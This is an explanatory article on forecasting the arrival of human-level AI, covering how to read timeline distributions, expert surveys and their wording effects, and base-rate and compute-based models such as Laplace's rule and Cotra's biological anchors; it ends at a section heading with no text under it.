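# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive: setting a probability range, revising it and acting on it

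## What a timeline forecast says and how to read one

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of artificial intelligence will arrive. That level is usually some version of human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Two related terms are also common: artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose definition varies between sources, and transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Individual researchers, forecasting groups, prediction websites and survey organisers all publish timelines. People want them mainly for planning, because safety research, new laws and international agreements can take years and nobody knows how much time there is to complete them.

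Most timelines reach the public as a single year that summarises a probability distribution. Two summaries of the same distribution can differ by several years, so anyone comparing forecasts has to know which summary each forecaster gave.

### The parts of the curve

Suppose a forecaster divides 100 points among the years ahead, giving more points to more likely years and reserving some for "much later, or never". Each point represents a one per cent probability. The points plotted by year form the distribution, and the year with the most points is its mode.

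Adding up the points from left to right gives the cumulative curve, whose height at 2035 is the chance that the AI in question has arrived by the end of 2035. The curve never falls, and it need not reach 100% if the forecaster thinks the event may never happen. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year where it crosses 10% to the year where it crosses 90%, which leaves a 1 in 5 chance that arrival falls outside the interval.

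The hazard rate is the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived earlier. Actuaries use the same measure for deaths. Few people die at 103 because few live that long, but anyone who is 103 has a high chance of dying within the year. Similarly, a distant year can have very little probability in a timeline forecast and still have a substantial hazard rate, because most of the probability falls in earlier years.

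Timeline curves tend to climb steeply over the next few years, peak, and then decline slowly towards late dates. Statisticians call this long decline a right tail. It arises partly because the event cannot happen before today but can be delayed indefinitely. Forecasters are also unsure how fast progress will be, and a slowdown by some factor delays the date more than a speed-up by the same factor brings it forward. If the remaining work would take six years at the expected pace, it would take three years at double that pace and twelve at half, which is three years early or six years late.

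Growth in computing power and human labour may also slow down, so that each further step of progress takes more calendar time than the last. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on its blog whether another year of data would narrow its forecast. The group replied that it probably would, but that they might become less confident if the data pointed to later dates, because the uncertainty would spread over more years on the right side of the forecast and because they project this growth to be slower further out.

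### Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Futures Project, is among the best-known proponents of early dates. In January 2026 the group posted his probability distribution for the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord analyzed the distribution two months later in Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines*, the source of most of the figures below.

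Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he considered most likely for TED-AI to arrive, was 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by the end of that year, so he thought it probably would not. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) gives his median as December 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast has a long right tail, with the 10% point about three years before the median and the 90% point at least twenty years after it.

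Ord also divided the curve into US presidential terms. The second column of the table gives his percentages, and the rest is calculated from them.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative chance by its end | Chance if it has not arrived before | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% | about 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% | about 15% |
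| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – | – | at most about 6% up to 2050 |

The fourth column accounts for the probability already used up in earlier terms. Kokotajlo put 28 of his 100 points before January 2029, which leaves 72. The next term holds 35 of those 72, or 49%, and the term after that holds 13 of the remaining 37, or 35%. The drop from 35% to 13% in the second column therefore exaggerates how much less likely he thought arrival would become if it hadn't already happened. The number of points falls by nearly two thirds, but the yearly hazard falls by only about a third, from 15% to 10%. If no TED-AI exists by 2037, then on this curve something has probably turned out to be harder than it looked, and each later year carries a smaller chance.

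Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

### What a single number leaves out

The most likely year in a forecast, its mode, can still have a low probability. The mode of the early-2026 curve was 2028, but the cumulative chance reached 10% during 2027 and 28% by January 2029, which leaves at most about 18 percentage points for 2028 itself.

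The median does better, but listeners tend to supply a range of their own. Ord, writing in March 2026, counted 4 years to Kokotajlo's median of 2030 (to December 2030 it was nearly five), and he expects almost everyone to hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". But the cumulative chance rises only from 28% in January 2029 to 50% in December 2030, so the chance of arrival in 2029 or 2030, roughly the years such a listener has in mind, is only about 22%. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands the curve and sums it up as "no idea", because arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside even that range. As Ord admits, this undersells the curve, which still puts a 63% chance on arrival before January 2033.

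An 80% interval shows how wide a forecast is but not how the probability is distributed within it. "From 2027 to after 2050" would fit an even spread over the whole quarter-century just as well as it fits Kokotajlo's concentration of probability before 2033. Forecasters rarely quote the ordinary average, with good reason, since it depends on the part of the curve they know least about. Shifting the last tenth of the probability from around 2060 to around 2160 would move the average by ten years without changing the mode, the median or the 80% interval.

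*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years, and many readers took its title as a firm prediction. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. In the winter of 2025–26, after the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, reported that the date had slipped. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers had compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, the new model's "arrival date with median parameters".

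A forecasting model has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI abilities are growing. A forecaster can set every input to its middle value and run the model once to get a date, or run it thousands of times with inputs drawn at random and take the median of the resulting dates. The two answers sometimes differ considerably. The papers also attributed to Kokotajlo the output that the group's website showed by default, which was based on his colleague Eli Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but subtracting a 2027 mode from a 2030 median gives the wrong size for that delay.

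The group separates a model's output from each person's "all-things-considered" forecast, which corrects for what the model omits. In January 2026 Lifland put his own median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out ways AI would speed up hardware research and the wider economy. Some forecasts are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A delay caused by a government-imposed slowdown would therefore not have proved them wrong.

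### Similar curves, different quotations

Two people with the same probability distribution can sound as if they disagree. Using Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, one could truthfully warn that there was more than a 1 in 4 chance of TED-AI before the next president took office. The other could say, just as truthfully, that TED-AI would probably not arrive in this presidential term, and that there was more than a 1 in 3 chance it would not arrive in the next one either.

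Ord thinks a substantial part of the public disagreement comes from people "describing different parts of the same elephant". Those who worry about early arrival talk about the next few years because the stakes are so high, even if they think arrival that soon is unlikely. More cautious people talk about the most probable years, and say that arrival in ten to twenty years is more likely than in two or three. Both views fit Ord's own curve for transformative AI, which has its median in 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He also compares the curves that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped considerably.

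It is hard to say how much of the disagreement disappears in this way, and Ord does not try to measure it. A more recent case suggests that a good part remains. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November 2026. Their headline forecasts look far apart, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But these forecasts are for different events, and only Erdil's is a median. When both men estimated the chance that an explosive speed-up in AI research would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure called for a serious plan. Erdil traced the remaining gap to whether AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computing power,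 with each gain helping to produce the next. He thought the evidence was too thin to give that high odds.

### How evidence moves a curve

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a disagreement like that one. A person starts with a prior, the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. They then work out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. The larger the ratio, the higher the probability they should now give the first hypothesis. This updated probability is called the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

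Under the rule, a result matters to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, so an impressive result may count for little. If Kokotajlo and Erdil both expected next year's models to do well on some exam, a high score should hardly change anyone's forecast, because it is about equally likely on either view. A measured speedup in one company's research, caused by AI, should change forecasts more, because it is much more likely if the feedback loop is strong than if it is weak.

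The passage of time without TED-AI is also evidence. Suppose it has not arrived by January 2029, and a person who still holds the early-2026 curve has learned nothing else. They remove the 28% they had put on earlier dates and scale up the remaining 72% proportionally to 100%. The presidential term starting that month then gets 49%, the following term 18%, and all later dates 33%. The median moves from December 2030 to early 2033, even though the person has not changed their mind about how AI progress works. A median that moves later as the years pass therefore doesn't prove that the forecasting was bad, though the absence of TED-AI counts more against a forecaster who gave the earlier years most of the probability than against one who gave them 28%.

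### What "short" and "long" have meant

Much of the debate uses no numbers. People have "short timelines" or "long timelines", and the meaning of both has drifted. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the drift in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April 2025. Before ChatGPT, she recalled, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start at once because it could take just as long. This was a bold position at the time, and she cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of more than 10% by 2036. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign of such AI arriving in the next 30 years or so, and that attention belonged to present problems such as bias and surveillance.

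By 2025 many in the second camp had come to expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, the range that had once defined the first camp, and a "short" timeline had come to mean a few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

The shift is clearest among people who follow AI closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only in the technology circles she knew. The commenter described a roomful of computational physicists who, when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs, laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Within those circles, the meanings of "short" and "long" have kept changing. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that hugely transformative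 events may well come "within months rather than years". Erdil's median of 2040 is fourteen years away, which would have counted as a short timeline in 2016, yet in November 2026 Patel asked him, as a guest, to explain why superintelligence was unlikely to come soon.

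## Choosing the event and wording the question

In November 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil gave dates for different events, which alone can put two forecasts decades apart. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave even odds by 2116, although the two events are nearly identical if taken literally. Forecasters therefore have to define the event before they can date it, and anyone who collects other people's forecasts also has to decide how to word the question.

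### Seven events and what each requires

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from surveys that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led since 2016. The AGI event comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The table's definition of AGI is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI. Ord's own forecast was for transformative AI.

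| Event | What has to be true | Cost | Physical work | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included | Not needed |
| FAOL | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Included | Not needed |
| LEAP's AGI | A system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour | Excluded | The system must be on sale, but employers need not have switched to it |
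| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No figure, though price would affect the company's choice | Excluded | Only inside the company |
| SAR | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI | No figure, though price would affect the company's choice | Excluded | Not needed |
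| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated | Excluded | Not needed |
| Transformative AI | AI is capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | None stated | None stated | Not strictly, but progress would double only once people used the AI |

Software that did all the world's desk work but could not wire a house would count as TED-AI, and as AGI on LEAP's definition, but not as HLMI. Wiring a new home was one of 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, and the researchers expected AI to manage it later than all but three of the others. A system that cost three times a professional's wage to run could also meet LEAP's definition, but it would be too expensive to count as HLMI.

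The Automated Coder and the SAR have to master only one line of work, and there are reasons to expect it to be automated early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's, and automating those workflows would give them an edge over competitors. A forecaster can therefore expect the SAR within a year or two and HLMI much later without contradiction.

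Surveys can use the same term for different events. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In Grace's 2016 survey the equivalent date was 2061. The two surveys defined HLMI differently and asked different people, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that experts had become more cautious. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a much lower bar than Grace's, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also included many people who had attended conferences on AGI. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was. Müller and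 Bostrom later thought they should have specified what they meant by "most", since most professions are not the same as the professions in which most people work.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. They sent most questions to a random part of the sample, so 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive and 774 estimated when FAOL would. Because they assigned the questions at random, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions and not from the people.

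| Event | 2022 survey, 50% chance by | 2023 survey, 50% chance by | 2023 survey, 10% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These figures are now out of date. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and Todd (2026) found that AI has since advanced faster than either superforecasters or AI experts expected (*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

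A 15% response rate raises the worry that the respondents were unrepresentative, but Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* on the method gives several reasons to think the effect is modest. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid respondents and compared them with people who had not replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A higher response rate would therefore probably have made the HLMI date earlier, but by far less than the 69 years that separate HLMI from FAOL.

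That gap is hard to explain. The instructions for both questions were to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether the respondents really expected the world to have AI that does everything better than people and then "sit on that for several generations". Different people answered the two questions, so no single respondent need have believed this, but it is a fair objection to anyone who treats both dates as considered forecasts.

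Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, and they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The order of questions differed as well. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. This probably matters a good deal, because people who have just thought of the most stubborn job they can imagine will then date the automation of that job. (The category they named most often was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes the work that the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over first.)

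Some respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasting, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", so a researcher spending a quarter of an hour on a survey could easily make the same mistake.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

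The form of the question changes the answer even when the event stays the same. Half the respondents named the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form). After processing, the 50% point was 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away with the fixed-years form.

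The raw answers show the same thing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated them before any processing:

| Form of the HLMI question | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |

At a distance of 20 years, one group's median is 50% and the other's is 30%. The gap is larger for FAOL. When given fixed probabilities, the median respondent reached 50% after 70 years, but when given fixed years, the median respondent gave only 10% after 50 years. Respondents may be taking a hint from the form of the question. Someone who has to name a year for 90% must put nearly all of the probability before some date, while someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 years can leave much of it beyond the last one. Nobody knows which form is more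 accurate. Grace and colleagues weight them equally, so the published 2047 is a compromise between two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent supplies only three points, so Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth cumulative curve to each person's points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long right tail. They then averaged the heights of all the curves in each future year. The published date is the year in which this average reached 50%.

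A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found some poor fits, including one where a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed.

How the curves are averaged matters far more. Suppose three people give the chance of HLMI by some early year as 5%, 10% and 90%. The median is 10%, but the one confident person pulls the mean up to 35%. For a much later year they might say 10%, 95% and 100%. The median is then 95%, but the one doubter pulls the mean down to 68%. Using medians instead of means therefore gives later dates at the start of the curve, earlier dates at the end, and a narrower range. Averaging the years directly would be useless, because a few respondents gave such large numbers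 that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski preferred medians. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered HLMI and FAOL two wordings of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

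Pooling moves the 50% date 26 years later than the well-known 2047. Yet the 80% date comes out slightly earlier than for HLMI alone, even though the pool includes the much later FAOL answers. The earlier 80% date results from the narrowing effect of medians, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that medians are an improvement. The case for pooling is better than the case for medians. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only HLMI. Readers of those six saw the earlier date and had no hint that a near-identical question had produced one about seventy years later. On the other hand, if the FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption or about the last job that is hard to automate, a pooled date mixes two events and describes neither. Quoting both dates with their definitions avoids this.

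### Asking what a panel will agree on

LEAP worded its AGI question differently in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

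The year 2050 is the midpoint only of the 80% of cases in which the panel does come to agree. The overall probability that it agrees by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions, but it is a better summary than 2050. The same calculation using superforecasters' answers gives a chance of about 40% by 2047.

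The advantage of a question about agreement is that somebody can settle it. Otherwise, forecasters could argue for years about whether a system outperforms professionals in every office job. The disadvantage is that panellists have to predict what people will conclude as well as what machines will be able to do. A majority might recognise AGI several years after it arrives, declare it too early because they are too easily impressed, or never agree because the definition leaves room for dispute. The Institute's own post defines the event inconsistently. Its main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes the event as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder.

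The answers to such questions are also easy to misreport. In 2025 LEAP asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But the same average can reflect different probabilities. If every expert were certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose "rapid", the average would be 23%, yet nobody would expect the panel as a whole to judge progress rapid. The average would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody would. After criticism, notably from a writer who posts as titotal, the Institute reworded its report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* to match the question it had asked. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because it asks directly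 for the probability of a majority.

### What makes a definition usable

A forecast is of little use if nobody can tell whether it came true, and this would be hard to tell for several of the seven events. HLMI and FAOL depend on what machines *could* do, so if nobody ever builds a robot to judge dog shows, people would have to guess whether one was feasible. The Automated Coder depends on a choice that companies are unlikely to face, since none will dismiss all its engineers to test whether it still needs them. An outsider could look for indirect signs, such as the share of a company's code that people still write, but those signs would not be conclusive.

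The event should also match the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A labour ministry planning to retrain workers needs to know when employers will replace them, and none of the seven definitions requires that. For someone preparing for loss of control over AI, the defined events may come too late. On the forum LessWrong, where AI Impacts also posted the 2023 results, a commenter objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or FAOL, so their dates revealed little about the danger. That is a fair objection to relying on those two events. The SAR is closer to what such a person needs, because AI that speeds up AI research could leave very little time to react, even if it can't do physical work.

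Definitions that contain the word "every" have a further weakness, because their date depends on the hardest item on the list. Suppose machines can do 99% of tasks by 2035 but can't do the rest until 2075. HLMI then arrives in 2075, although almost everything that matters to employers or governments happened forty years earlier. Two forecasters could agree about the first 99% and still give dates decades apart. LEAP's definition reduces the problem by requiring only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, but it still includes every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date. The definition of TED-AI uses "virtually all", which allows some exceptions, but someone has to judge how many are too many.

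Ord defends thresholds that are vague but relevant, and transformative AI is a clear example. People make plans because AI may change civilisation, so a rough date for that change can help them more than an exact date for something they don't care about. An uncertainty of a few years about what counts as the threshold also makes little difference to a forecast as wide as his.

The objection to a vague threshold is that it protects the forecaster. If AI doubles the output of some sciences by a given date and leaves others unchanged, a person who predicted transformative AI by then and a person who predicted the opposite can both claim success. They may have disagreed only about what "transformative" means. The harm is greater for narrow forecasts, because a forecast of 50% by the end of 2027 is of little use if the definition leaves the date uncertain by three years. LEAP's panel vote would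 help in either case, since a panel can vote on whether AI has changed civilisation as readily as on whether it meets a list of criteria. The forecasters would need to name the panel and the voting rule before they give their dates.

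## Building a first estimate from base rates and trends

Once forecasters have defined the event, they have three common ways to get a starting distribution for its date. A base rate uses only how long people have tried and failed. A compute model estimates how much computing power it would take to train the AI, and when somebody could afford it. Extrapolation extends a measured trend in what AI can do. The results vary widely. The simplest base rate puts the median in 2097, one compute model puts it in 2036, and one extrapolation has AI completing year-long software projects between 2029 and 2031.

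### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies equally to an unbroken run of failures.

Treat each year of AI research as a trial that succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and give every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance of m more failures after n have already happened. The chance of success within the next m years is whatever remains:

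m/(n + m + 1)

Historians usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70 in 2026. The chance of success within 20 years is then 20/91, or 22%. The formula reaches one half when m equals n + 1, so the median is 71 years away, in 2097. The 80% interval is wide, from about 2034 to 2665, because each failure lowers the estimate of p and therefore the estimated chance of later success.

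Applied in 1956, when n is zero, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is obviously too high. Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson kept the form of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If that chance is 1 in X, and failures lower it at the rate Davidson prefers, the formula becomes m/(n + m + X − 1). Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

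| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 20 years of 2026 | Years to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 169 |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 369 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1,069 |

Nobody can measure the first-trial probability, and it affects the result more than any other choice. To estimate it, Davidson considered broader classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible projects that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to complete, and asked how likely such a project is to succeed in its first year. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

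The start date matters less. Someone who thinks serious work began only in 2000, not 1956, can ignore the 44 years of failure in between. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, ignoring those years raised Davidson's estimate of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%.

The unit of a trial has a larger effect. Switching from years to months barely changes Laplace's answer, but Davidson also measured trials by effort, counting each one as a given percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the period to 2036 would contain many trials relative to the number so far. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. After blending these versions and giving 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, he arrived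 at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, thought the approach useless, arguing that AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson's answer is that nobody has to take the trials literally. The formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, and the choice of inputs affects the result far more than the distribution's shape. This answers the objection about trials, but the first-trial probability is still a guess.

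A more serious limitation is that Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Such a person wouldn't know that AI can write software. Setting aside disputed readings of AI's abilities may have been reasonable in 2021, but by 2026 it means ignoring most of the relevant evidence. The base rate is still useful against overconfidence that AGI will arrive late. By Davidson's estimate, past failure alone can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Someone who goes lower must think that, even before research began, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

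### When enough computing power becomes affordable

In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020, using biology for reference points, or anchors.

Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹ operations. She placed four anchors between them, one based on the information in the human genome and three based on neural networks about as large as the brain. Those three differed in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. She weighted the anchors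 to get a single distribution over the compute required.

The other half of the model turns compute into dates. The amount of computation a developer can buy grows with spending and with cheaper hardware, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after an initial jump, until it reached a limit set by the size of the economy. The median came out around 2050. (She has since moved her personal forecast earlier.)

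The three growth rates can be added together when they are measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each of the two halvings every two and a half years contributes 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and the doubling every two years contributes 0.15, so Cotra's assumptions together give about 0.39 a year. If the best systems were ten orders of magnitude short of the requirement, closing the gap would take about 26 years.

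Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much an AI needs from how much the brain uses. An AI could need far less than the biological figures if researchers had the right ideas, but no affordable amount would be enough if they had the wrong ones. Assuming that better algorithms halve the requirement at a steady rate can't account for ideas nobody has had yet. He also pointed to the method's record, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared brains with computers in 1988 and expected supercomputers to match the human brain by about 2010.

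Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he valued the model more as a rough bound on the date than as a way to pinpoint it. If brute force with known methods would be enough by some year, new ideas can only make the date earlier. This is a reasonable defence, but a forecaster who accepts it should treat the model's median as more likely to be too late than too early. The bound also holds only if one of the anchors is high enough and money and hardware continue to grow.

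Later work kept the structure of Cotra's model but dropped the biology. In 2023 the research group Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, compared with Cotra's 0.12. In the example above, replacing her figure with the middle of that range, 0.43, raises the total to 0.70 a year and cuts the wait from 26 years to 14. Faster growth also makes uncertainty about the requirement matter less. The seventeen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors would take 44 years to cover at the slower pace and 24 at the faster one, provided that growth lasts.

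Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how sensitive the Direct Approach model is to these inputs. She replaced some of Epoch AI's defaults with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included specialists in other fields as well as AI.

| Input or result | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
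| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The same model therefore gives medians 29 years apart. Growth in spending contributed most to the difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' inputs proved inaccurate. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, less than the $60 million Epoch AI estimated for 2023.

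The model gave much higher probabilities than the tournament's forecasters did, even when it ran on their own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer when asked directly was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The direct question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, so some forecasters may have doubted that even very capable AI would make the economy grow that fast. Others may have rejected the premise that enough compute produces the capability. The model can't settle either doubt, because it assumes that premise.

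### Extending the trend in time horizons

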